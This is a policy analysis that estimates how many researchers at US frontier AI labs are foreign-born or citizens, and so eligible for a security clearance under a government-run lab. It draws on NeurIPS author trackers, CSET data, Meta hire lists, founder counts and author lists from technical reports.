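# The foreign-born share of the US frontier AI research workforce, and how much of it could be cleared

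## What is being counted and why citizenship matters

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. In the United States, these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If the US government ran or took over one of these labs and classified its work, how many of the current researchers could stay? Company-level figures are not public, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence such as conference papers, named research teams, visa records and surveys of scientists.

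Citizenship largely determines who is eligible for a security clearance, a government finding that lets a person receive classified information up to a stated level. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), in the Federal Register, generally reserves clearances for US citizens. A non-citizen can at most get a Limited Access Authorization, a permission limited to a specific program or project. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Defense Department's clearance agency, DCSA, distinguishes this authorization from a clearance.

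Proposals for a government-run lab have circulated since at least 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that recommendation and a RAND finding that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of work and more than 100 interviews about how to set up and secure such a program. The idea also has support outside security circles. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued for public ownership because oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology.

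The same problem arises with measures much milder than nationalization. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examined how the government might borrow outside AI experts for a few weeks or months in a crisis, and found that the work would often require clearances that are unavailable to the "significant portion" of AI experts in America who are not citizens. That portion is hard to estimate, partly because the available statistics use similar labels for different groups of people.

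### Five groups of researchers

For the purpose of clearances, a lab's researchers fall into five groups.

US-born citizens are the simplest group. The group should also include people born abroad to American parents, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Foreign-Born* defines the foreign-born as anyone who was not a US citizen at birth. A researcher born in Munich to an American mother who passed on her citizenship counts as native-born in the official statistics.

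Naturalized citizens are foreign-born people who have become Americans. The executive order requires citizenship but does not distinguish between citizens by birth and by naturalization, so naturalized citizens can qualify for a clearance, although investigators may closely examine their foreign ties. A figure for "immigrants" or "foreign talent" includes them, so treating that figure as the number of people a classified project would have to exclude wrongly counts them as ineligible.

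Green-card holders, or lawful permanent residents, can live and work in the United States indefinitely. Many have been in the country for a decade, and employers can treat them like citizens for most purposes. However, they cannot get a security clearance until they naturalize.

Temporary-visa holders include researchers on the H-1B, the main employer-sponsored visa for specialized occupations, and recent graduates still working under student status. Like green-card holders, they are non-citizens, but most are further from citizenship because they generally need a green card first.

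The last group is staff in offices abroad, who are defined by location rather than immigration status. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other labs have research offices outside the United States. Most of the staff in those offices are presumably not Americans. DCSA prohibits contractors from posting a foreign national abroad on a program that involves classified access, so even with the exceptional permission for non-citizens, these researchers could not work on such a program from their current offices. An American in the London office could hold a clearance, though the people running a classified project might well want that person back in the United States.

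Refugees and people with asylum do not fit this scheme perfectly, because export-control law treats them like green-card holders even if they do not yet have green cards. For clearance purposes, they are non-citizens.

### One researcher under four labels

The labels can differ widely for the same person. Lin, a hypothetical researcher, was born in Chengdu and earned her first degree in Beijing in 2010. She then moved to the United States for a doctorate, joined a frontier lab on an H-1B visa in 2016, received a green card in 2019 and became a US citizen in 2025.

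| Way of classing Lin | On a visa, 2010–2019 | With a green card, 2019–2025 | As a citizen, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Foreign-born | Foreign-born | Foreign-born |
| First degree | Chinese origin | Chinese origin | Chinese origin |
| Citizenship | Non-citizen | Non-citizen | US citizen |
| Export-control status | Foreign person | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person |
| Security clearance | Ineligible | Ineligible | Can qualify |

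Birthplace and first degree never change, which makes them convenient for researchers who have only a CV, but they are the two measures with no legal bearing on whether Lin is a citizen. The best-known counts of AI talent rely on the first degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* assigns "origin" by undergraduate degree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which followed up a sample of 675 authors from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls the undergraduate country "a rough proxy for country of origin".

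The proxy works for Lin, but a tracker would wrongly class as American a researcher whose family moved from Chengdu to California when he was six and who later studied at Berkeley, or a student from Mumbai who came to MIT at eighteen. It would also wrongly class as foreign an American who took a first degree in Toronto. The first two cases are probably more common than the third at US labs. If so, a count of foreign-educated researchers will understate the foreign-born share, but degrees alone can't show by how much.

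Some figures mix the two measures. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were "foreign-born or foreign-educated" as of July 2023. Read literally, this includes anyone who meets either condition, so the foreign-born share of that group was at most roughly 70 percent. The figure also includes naturalized citizens and any Americans by birth who studied abroad.

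A person's export-control status is a legal category that can change at a different time from their citizenship. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines an individual as a "foreign person" if they are not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, usually called a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that this rule stops applying once a foreign national has a green card. The rule therefore stopped applying to releases to Lin in 2019, six years before she could qualify for a clearance.

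Before 2019, the employer would have had to treat a release to Lin as an export to China. If she had become a Canadian citizen before moving to the United States, the release would have counted as an export to Canada, because under the Code of Federal Regulations the export is to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. MacroPolo would still have listed her as Chinese by origin. The separate rules for military technology are stricter and treat the release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff.

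The phrase "foreign national" has more than one meaning. Boston College notes that people often use it as a synonym for "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders. DCSA's use of the term includes "intending citizens", and in the discussion of clearances it is best read as any non-citizen.

The difference can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 foreign-born researchers, 30 have naturalized, 30 hold green cards and 40 are on temporary visas. A survey of birthplace would count all 100, a classified project would exclude the 70 who are not citizens, and an export-control order would cover only the 40 on temporary visas. The Commerce Department's restriction in June 2026, which barred foreign persons from two Anthropic models, applied to this last group. Politicians sometimes use other categories. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton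 and ten Republican colleagues asked the Energy Department to expel "Chinese nationals or resident aliens" from the laboratories behind its Genesis Mission AI program. As worded, the request would cover green-card holders but not an Indian on a temporary visa.

### The choice of denominator

Published percentages about AI talent also use different populations. IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) states that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI startups, which is a share of companies, and that most PhD-level AI talent in the United States is foreign-born, which is a share of people with doctorates. Neither figure measures the staff of a frontier lab, where some strong researchers have no doctorate and most employees are not founders. *Talent in, talent out*, a European data brief from interface, sorts AI talent into tiers, starting with "Tier 0", which covers people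 in non-technical roles and people who have shown an interest in AI while working in other fields. The foreign-born share of a pool that broad could differ a good deal from the share among people who train models.

A lab's foreign-born share could plausibly be measured among all employees, the technical staff, or the few hundred people who design and train the main models, and the choice can change the result.

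| Part of the lab | People | Foreign-born | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core model-training staff | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Other technical staff | 700 | 350 | 50% |
| Non-technical staff | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| All technical staff | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |
| All employees | 3,000 | 1,060 | 35% |

Someone could truthfully describe this lab as 35, 56 or 70 percent foreign-born. The example assumes that the share rises toward the research core. It is reasonable to guard against that pattern, because sales, legal and policy jobs draw more on the domestic labor market than research does.

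The most useful group to count when assessing a government takeover is research staff, meaning the people who design, train, test or scale models. A classified project would have much more trouble replacing them than replacing accountants, because they know why the last training run failed. Counting only the core team would be better in principle, because a project might survive losing a third of its technical staff but then stall if a dozen people left one group. But the labs do not publish those rosters, and the public headcounts are vague. LawAI, for instance, says that "hundreds" of researchers work directly on alignment, safety and security at companies like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but this figure covers only one specialty and is not broken down by citizenship.

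The citizen share also depends on whether staff abroad are counted. Suppose the invented lab has 1,000 technical staff in US offices, 600 of them US citizens, and another 200 abroad, ten of them US citizens. The citizen share is 60 percent in the US offices and about 51 percent worldwide. Visa records cover only staff in the US offices, while a technical report's author list may well include staff abroad. An estimate that combines the two sources without adjusting for this difference will be off even if it identifies everyone's citizenship correctly.

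### From foreign-born to clearable

The estimate proceeds in three steps. It starts with the share of research staff who are foreign-born, then asks what part of them have naturalized, and finally asks how many of the resulting citizens could and would get through the clearance process. The first two steps give the citizen share, which consists of everyone who was a citizen at birth plus the foreign-born who have since become citizens:

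citizen share = (1 − F) + F × n

If F is the foreign-born share of a lab's researchers and n is the fraction of the foreign-born who have naturalized, the citizen share is (1 − F) + F × n. If 60 percent of the researchers are foreign-born and 30 percent of those have naturalized, the citizen share is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 58 percent. Treating every foreign-born researcher as a non-citizen would give 40 percent.

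In this example, raising F by ten percentage points lowers the citizen share by seven points, and raising n by ten points lifts it by six. The two inputs therefore matter about equally, though public argument has focused almost entirely on F. With F fixed at 60 percent, the citizen share rises from 46 to 70 percent as the naturalized fraction n rises from 10 to 50 percent. Even if nothing were known about n, the citizen share could not be lower than 1 − F.

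The foreign-born share and the naturalization rate have to describe the same people. Naturalization takes years, so a rate for all foreign-born scientists, many of them in mid-career, will probably be too high for a lab full of people who recently finished their doctorates. Where the data allow, it is also better to do the calculation separately for each country of birth and add up the results. Waiting times for green cards differ by country of birth, so two labs with the same foreign-born share could have quite different numbers of citizens if one hired mostly from India and the other mostly from Britain.

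Using the foreign-educated share in place of F introduces errors that partly offset each other. A researcher who came from Chengdu at six and studied at Berkeley is wrongly counted as US-born, but the citizen total is still right if he has naturalized, as many who arrive in childhood do. A student from Mumbai who came to the US for her degree is also counted as US-born, and therefore as a citizen, which makes the total too high if she is still on a visa. An American with a Toronto degree is counted as foreign-born, and the formula treats people in that group as citizens only at the rate n, which makes the total too low.

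The last step multiplies the citizen share by the fraction of those citizens who would agree to apply for a clearance and be approved in time. That fraction cannot exceed one, so the clearable share cannot exceed the citizen share unless more of the staff naturalize. The time limit has to be explicit because the clearable share would be very different in the first month of a takeover than two years in. According to LawAI, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to more than a year.

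## Counting the authors of leading conference papers

To estimate F, the foreign-born share, an analyst needs a list of researchers and some indication of where each came from. Conferences publish their authors' names, and many authors post their degrees and jobs online. Several of the most widely quoted estimates of foreign AI talent come from matching NeurIPS author names to these career histories.

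### How the Global AI Talent Tracker works

The longest-running project of this kind is the Global AI Talent Tracker. The think tank MacroPolo produced editions for the 2019 and 2022 conferences before it closed in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a third edition in September 2026, covering the 2025 conference.

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how its staff drew a random sample of accepted papers and listed every author, which gave 675 authors from 175 papers for 2019 and 867 authors from 186 papers for 2022. They then looked up each author on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. They recorded the university and country of the author's first degree and of the highest degree finished or under way. They also recorded the current employer, whether it was a company or a university, and whether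 the author was still a graduate student. If a paper gave several affiliations for an author, they used the one in the author's email address. The resulting tables show what share of authors at US institutions had taken a first degree in the United States, China or elsewhere.

MacroPolo recorded both the country where each researcher works and the country where their employer has its headquarters. Its *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) breaks down US researchers, including current graduate students, by origin. It uses the headquarters country, so a researcher in Microsoft's Beijing lab would count towards the US total. The effect is probably small, but it may be why the Chinese-educated share of the US pool in 2019 appears as 27 percent in one place and 29 percent in another.

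MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. That is about the margin for a random sample of 186 papers, whereas 867 people drawn individually would give about 3 points. The wider margin is safer because co-authors often share a lab or a home country, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. Estimates for the United States alone have an even wider margin because they rely on roughly 400 authors in 2019 and 360 in 2022.

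### What changed in the 2025 edition

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang kept the old definition of origin as the country of the first degree but greatly enlarged the sample, to more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers accepted in 2025. The career histories came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and list their own education and jobs. AI coding tools helped process the data and people checked the results, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

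Random error is almost negligible in a sample of that size, but the sample may be biased. MacroPolo picked papers at random and searched for every author. Carnegie could use only the 10,280 authors whose histories were complete, and the 15,000 or so it left out may differ from them. A professor might list only recent posts, for instance, while a student who has just created a profile fills in everything. If the foreign-educated share were ten points lower among the missing US-based authors than among those in the sample, the share among all US-based authors would be about six points lower than in the sample.

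There is some reason to take this seriously, because two separate counts of the same conference in the same year differ by six percentage points. The Economist found that 51 percent of the 2025 authors had started out in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma. Carnegie's figure is 57 percent. The definitions may differ slightly, since City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes the Economist's group as researchers who "began their careers in China".

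Most coverage of the new edition was about where the world's leading researchers now work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reported that the US share fell from 46.4 percent in 2022 to 34.2 percent in 2025, while China's rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent. These figures don't measure the mix of American and foreign researchers within the United States, which stayed roughly the same.

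### Two-thirds of US-based authors have a foreign first degree

The 2025 split below is this report's own calculation from three percentages in the Carnegie study.

Out of every 1,000 authors, 130 took their first degree in the United States. Of those, 89 percent, or about 116, work there. The United States employs 342 of the 1,000 altogether, so:

US first-degree share = (0.13 × 0.89) / 0.342 ≈ 0.34

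About 34 percent of US-based authors therefore have a US first degree and about 66 percent have a foreign one. Because of rounding, the 13 percent could be anywhere from 12.5 to 13.5 percent and the 89 percent anywhere from 88.5 to 89.5 percent, so the share with a US first degree could be anywhere from about 32 to 35 percent.

헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report on the study, gives 3,514 authors working in the United States. Of these, 2,300 (65.5 percent) came from another country, meaning that they had a foreign first degree, and the other 1,214 (34.5 percent) had a US first degree.

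The formula also works for 2019, when the split was published. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 20 percent of authors that year had a US first degree and 59 percent worked at US institutions. MacroPolo found that about nine in ten of the American-educated authors had stayed in the country. With these inputs, the formula gives 30.5 percent, close to the published figure of 31.

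### Comparing the three editions

The 2022 edition has two versions with different results. In the original, MacroPolo reported that 75 percent of researchers at US institutions were of American or Chinese origin. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the Chinese share as 38 percent, which leaves 37 percent for researchers of American origin.

헤럴드경제 미주판 reports that in the 2025 data, 21.2 percent of the 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees work in the United States. They number about 1,251, or 36 percent of the US total. Compared with the earlier 38 percent, this would be a two-point fall in the Chinese-educated share, but the Carnegie Endowment describes a rise of four points since 2022.

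The two statements are compatible because Carnegie compares 2025 with a different set of 2022 figures. The Korean report counts 1,460 Chinese-educated authors in 2022, or 46.3 percent of the total, which implies a sample of about 3,150 people, far more than MacroPolo's 867. On those figures, Chinese-educated researchers made up about 32 percent of US-based authors in 2022, and Carnegie's four-point increase is the rise from there to 36 percent in 2025.

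| | 2019 | 2022, original | 2022, restated | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | about 3,150 | 10,280 |
| Share of all authors who work in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| *Of US-based authors:* | | | | |
| First degree in the US | 31% | about 37% | about 38% | 34.5% |
| First degree in China | 27% | 38% | about 32% | about 36% |
| First degree elsewhere | 42% | about 25% | about 30% | about 30% |

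The foreign-educated share of US-based authors was 69 percent in 2019, 62 or 63 percent in 2022 and 65.5 percent in 2025. The restated 2022 figure assumes that American-educated authors stayed in the country at the 2025 rate. The drop after 2019 is no larger than chance could produce in samples of 400 and 360, so it isn't evidence of a trend. The makeup of the foreign group does seem to have changed since 2019, with Chinese-educated authors now outnumbering all other foreign-educated authors combined.

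For countries other than China, the published figures are more detailed for 2019 than for 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 11 percent of researchers at US institutions in 2019 had taken their first degree in India and another 11 percent in Europe. For 2025, the headcounts and retention rates give upper limits on each country's share of the US pool. India produced 4 percent of all authors, or about 411 people, who would make up 12 percent of the pool if they all worked in the United States. MacroPolo found in 2022 that a fifth of Indian researchers had stayed in India, and at that rate the limit falls to about 9 percent. Limits can be calculated similarly for Europe, where 60 percent stayed, and for South Korea, where 77 percent did.

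| First degree | US-based authors, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 1,251 | about 36% |
| United States | 1,214 | 34.5% |
| India | at most 411 | at most 12% |
| Europe without the UK | at most 263 | at most 7.5% |
| South Korea | at most 134 | at most 4% |
| All other countries | at least 241 | at least 7% |

More of the US-based authors in the sample took their first degree in China than in the United States, though only by about 40 people.

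### Conflicting figures under the tracker's name

People searching for the tracker may also find a page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0, on a website named archivemacropolo. It places 72 percent of China-educated researchers in the United States and 11 percent in China, whereas the Carnegie Endowment found 69 percent in China in 2025 and 57 percent in 2022. For 2019, the page gives 16 percent in China, but MacroPolo published 34 percent.

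Sampling cannot explain gaps this wide. If 72 percent of Carnegie's 5,903 Chinese-educated authors worked in the United States, that would be about 4,250 people, but Carnegie found only 3,514 US-based authors of any origin. The sample on the archive page is also hard to make sense of. According to its methodology, it covers all authors of accepted papers at three conferences, except purely industry authors where the compilers could exclude them. The three conferences had 9,087 papers in total, but the sample has only 4,622 researchers, or about one for every two papers. NeurIPS 2025 had more than four authors per paper.

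Others have repeated the numbers anyway. Just Security has quoted figures from the site as MacroPolo's, and a July policy handout by NSPC Batten (2026) repeats the 72 percent, attributing it to "one AI research tracker". Another page on the site, *US AI research landscape*, puts the foreign-born share of researchers at top US institutions above 65 percent for 2024. This is close to the 65.5 percent from Carnegie's headcounts but should not count as confirmation.

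### The most prominent researchers, and whether they stay

Another approach is to select researchers by reputation. *Voices of Innovation* (2023), by Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal of Georgetown's research center CSET, is the source of the estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. They took AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 by authors with a US affiliation, and listed the 100 people with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each.) Because many people appeared on more than one list, the three lists together contained 217 people.

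Abdulla and Chahal then searched CVs, biographies, LinkedIn and media profiles. They placed a person in the foreign group if they found a birthplace, a high school or any university degree outside the United States. This criterion is much broader than the tracker's, which is based on the first degree, although they left doubtful cases out of the group. The group included at least 152 of the 217, or 70 percent. The lists differed little: 71 of the hundred most published, 69 of the hundred most cited and 77 of the hundred with the highest h-index.

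Just Security dates this estimate to July 2023, but the latest papers in the data are from 2021, and Abdulla and Chahal checked people's employment as of September 2022.

The 70 percent is close to the tracker's 65.5 percent, but the two figures describe rather different people. Most of the researchers in the CSET study were over 45, and about 74 percent were at universities when they published. Abdulla and Chahal think that most of the foreign group came to the United States before 2010, which would have given them far more time to become citizens than a typical lab employee has had. China accounts for 50 of the 217, or 23 percent, compared with 36 percent of US-based NeurIPS authors in 2025. India accounts for 14, the United Kingdom for 10 and Taiwan for 9.

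Both projects found that foreign researchers who reach the United States tend to stay. In CSET's foreign group, 87 percent still had a US affiliation in September 2022, including some who also held a post abroad. The 2019 tracker sample contained 100 researchers at US institutions with Chinese first degrees, and Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where they were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Because the group is only 100 people, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent.

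One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, so even a small outflow can matter a great deal to the competition between the two countries. The 87 matter more for estimating who could be cleared. By 2025 they had been in the country for at least six years, and many for longer. In that time a person can move from a student visa to a green card and sometimes to citizenship.

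New arrivals may be a shrinking part of the group. In the restated tracker figures, 31.8 percent of Chinese-educated authors worked in the United States in 2022 and 21.2 percent in 2025. Their number may not have fallen, because China now produces many more authors. Still, Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that the United States is having more trouble attracting Chinese researchers than keeping those it already has.

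### From first degree to birthplace

The tracker measures where people went to college, but its makers have sometimes described it as a measure of immigration or nationality. MacroPolo wrote in 2020 that over half of top researchers were "immigrants or foreign nationals", meaning that they worked outside the country of their first degree. That definition includes Americans who earned their first degree abroad and came home to work.

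The opposite mistake is to count an immigrant as an American, and MacroPolo acknowledged it early on. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the tracker, covered authors from NeurIPS 2018 and used the location of a person's high school whenever the staff could find it. When they could not, a researcher born in China with a US first degree counted as US-born. MacroPolo warned that this might make the Chinese share look too low. It also left out some authors at Chinese institutions because it lacked information about their degrees, which could affect the estimate too. The methodology for the later editions does not mention high schools.

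That early study also helps assess a cruder method, guessing origin from surnames. MacroPolo identified 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, checked a random sample of 69, and estimated that 955 of the 1,087 were Chinese-born. By that estimate, roughly one in eight was not, even before allowing for coding errors.

The 2025 headcounts make it possible to gauge the net effect of the two errors. Let *a* be the foreign-born fraction of US-based authors with a US first degree, and *b* the fraction of those with a foreign first degree who were US citizens at birth. The foreign-born share is then:

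F = 0.655 × (1 − b) + 0.345 × a

None of the tracker editions measures *a* or *b*. If *a* were 10 percent and *b* 5 percent, the errors would almost cancel and F would be 66 percent. If *a* were 30 percent and *b* 2 percent, F would be about 75 percent.

The 65.5 percent is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of the foreign-born share of these authors. Suppose that one in five of the 1,214 authors with US first degrees, or 243 people, was foreign-born. The tracker would then overstate the foreign-born share only if more than 243 of the 2,300 authors with foreign first degrees were Americans by birth. Very few of those Americans are likely to be among the 1,251 who went to college in China, so nearly a quarter of the remaining 1,049 would have to be Americans who went to India, Europe, Korea, Canada and so on for a first degree, which seems far too many.

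The breakdown by country is less reliable than the total. A student from Shanghai who went to college in Singapore counts as Singaporean, and MacroPolo counts Hong Kong degrees as Chinese. Clearance investigators care about a person's foreign ties, which may be to a country missing from the tracker's record of that person.

### Authors and lab staff

These counts cover only people who publish at a conference. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI release only part of their research, and many engineers who keep large training runs going have little reason to write conference papers. In 헤럴드경제 미주판's ranking of institutions by their presence at NeurIPS, Google was first in 2022, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google had dropped to seventh, and the rest of the top ten were universities. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not in the top ten in either year.

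The 2019 data suggest that students slightly lower the foreign share. MacroPolo estimated that international students made up more than 60 percent of the student authors in the United States and nearly 20 percent of the whole US pool. Students were therefore a little under a third of the pool, and the foreign-educated share among everyone else was a little over 70 percent, compared with 69 percent for the pool as a whole. The subsample is small, but it does not support the idea that the foreign share comes mainly from graduate schools.

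Working in industry does not seem to make much difference either, at least among famous researchers. Of the hundred most cited people in the CSET study, 61 worked in industry, far more than on the other two lists. Of the same hundred, 69 percent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, only two percentage points below the next-lowest list.

A conference sample from a few years ago also includes some students who now work at the labs. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many of the 87 researchers who stayed had moved from universities to companies since 2019. By 2025, 41 worked for US companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven large technology firms. These include Google and Meta, but also Tesla and Apple, which are not frontier labs.

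The main reason for doubt is that labs hire selectively, and a selective group can have a different mix of origins. In the 2018 study, MacroPolo estimated that about a quarter of all NeurIPS authors were Chinese-born. But only ten of the 113 authors whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, the most selective category, were Chinese-born. These numbers are small, and the field has changed a lot since then.

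A more recent comparison gives a similar result. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. About 36 percent of US-based NeurIPS authors have a first degree from China, which is a narrower criterion. If GPT-5's contributors resembled those authors in every other respect, about 55 percent of them would be foreign-educated, instead of 66 percent. Other labs may be quite different, since half of Meta's original superintelligence team was Chinese, according to a leaked list.

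## Counting named research teams, authors and founders at the labs

The labs' own personnel records would show whether their staff differ from conference authors, but no frontier lab publishes its headcount by citizenship or birthplace. Anthropic did not do so even in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that US companies file for investors before listing. In it, Anthropic warned about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as quoted by Rahman (2026) in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. It also listed nationalization of its technology as a risk, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. The filing gives no staff count, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

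Outsiders therefore have to work from names that the labs have released or that employees have leaked.

### Meta's superintelligence hires

The best-known list is in an internal memo from June 2025, obtained by Fortune (2025), in which Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs and named 11 researchers who were joining. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan) reported that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) says that almost all of the hires had doctorates from US universities, so "educated" must mainly refer to first degrees. All 11 would therefore count as foreign by birthplace and by first degree. None of these accounts gives their citizenship, and some who came for a doctorate many years ago may have naturalized.

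The 11 were far from a random sample. A random draw of 11 people from a group that was 65.5 percent foreign, like the US-based conference authors, would include no Americans about 1 time in 100. According to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, seven of the 11 came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware company. Meta chose them individually from its rivals and reportedly offered some recruits packages worth more than $100 million. The list mainly reflects who Meta most wanted that month and who was willing to leave.

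Researchers also move in groups. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta together the week before the memo, which eWeek noted did not mention them. Including people who move together, like including co-authors of a paper, makes a sample less informative than its size suggests.

The list also covers only a small part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which took in all of Meta's existing AI research and product teams. The memo did not list those teams' members individually, and the 11 do not include the lab's head, Alexandr Wang, who was born in New Mexico.

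A longer list, of much less certain origin, appeared in July 2025. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, a social media user posted 44 names and attributed them to an anonymous Meta employee. Reportedly, half of the people were from China and about 70 percent were researchers. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* adds that 75 percent were first-generation immigrants. It isn't clear how the compiler established any of this.

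If the percentages are right, 33 of the 44 were immigrants. If the list also includes all 11 people from the June memo, 22 of the other 33 were immigrants, or 67 percent. The Chinese-born share also falls, from seven of the 11 to about 15 of the 33. Without the most heavily recruited people, Meta's team looks a lot like the conference authors. However, a group of 33 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even if the list is genuine.

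The Chinese-born share of researchers may differ between labs. Metz and Tan describe a Chinese researcher, Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. One resignation doesn't prove a pattern, but if other Chinese researchers feel the same way, Anthropic will have a smaller Chinese-born share than Meta, and a figure for one lab will be a poor guide to the other.

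### Founders

Counts of founders are easier to check because founders are public figures. The Institute for Progress's *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) covers the 42 US-based companies on that year's Forbes "AI 50" list of startups. Twenty-five of them, or 60 percent, had at least one immigrant founder. Nine founders were born in India, eight in China and three in France. Earlier counts using the same list found 66 percent for 2019 and 65 percent for 2023. With only about 40 companies, three companies move the result by seven points, so these figures don't show a decline.

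The immigrant share of individual founders is probably much lower than this share of companies. The Institute for Progress counts 25 countries of origin, six of them with two founders each. If the 16 countries it does not name had one founder each, there were 48 immigrant founders. If the 42 companies had three founders on average, immigrants would make up 38 percent of all founders. The Institute for Progress mentions one immigrant among Anthropic's seven co-founders, the British-born Jack Clark, but puts the company in the same category as a startup founded entirely by immigrants.

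Founders also come from a different mix of countries. China accounts for about 17 percent of the 48 immigrant founders but more than half of the US-based NeurIPS authors with foreign first degrees. One possible reason is that people on employer-sponsored visas can take a research job at a lab much more easily than they can leave to start a company.

Most of the companies on the list build applications rather than train frontier models. It also covers only privately held companies, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms*, so it leaves out Google and Meta. Even at OpenAI, the founders are a poor guide to the current staff. The Institute for Progress names three immigrants among OpenAI's founders (Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba), but Musk left in 2018 and Sutskever in 2024.

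A count by birthplace can also easily go wrong. Axios, for example, first gave Sutskever's birthplace as Canada and then corrected it to Russia.

### Author lists

When a lab releases a model, it often publishes a technical report that credits hundreds of contributors, a much larger sample than its star hires or founders. After removing duplicates and people in non-research roles, an analyst can look up first degrees as the talent trackers do. The analyst should report how many people the search missed.

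Suppose a report has 300 authors and the analyst finds histories for 240 of them, of whom 150 have a foreign first degree. The foreign-educated share of the people found is 62.5 percent. For the full list, it could be as low as 50 percent if all 60 missing people went to college in the United States, or as high as 70 percent if none of them did. In general, if *m* is the fraction of authors found and *f* is the foreign-educated share among them, then:

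*m* × *f* ≤ share for the full list ≤ *m* × *f* + (1 − *m*)

The most thorough published example covers a Chinese lab. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from a collaboration between the Hoover Institution and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, examines the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. It draws on OpenAlex, an open catalog of research publications that records the institutions authors list on their papers. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of the 223 people and affiliations for 201. Of those 201, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had at some point been affiliated with a US institution.

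Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, adding two more papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Share missing | 10% | 24% |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 | 145 |
| As a share of those with known affiliations | 55% | 54% |
| Possible range for all authors | 50–60% | 41–65% |

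The main result barely changed between the two editions, but the possible range more than doubled in width because the search missed a larger share of the authors. The missing people are unlikely to be typical. In the first edition, the ten people with an OpenAlex profile but no known affiliation averaged only 4.4 publications each, so Zegart and Johnston think they were probably junior. Junior researchers at a US lab are the most likely to be on temporary visas, so a similar gap there could leave out many of the people who would be ineligible for a clearance.

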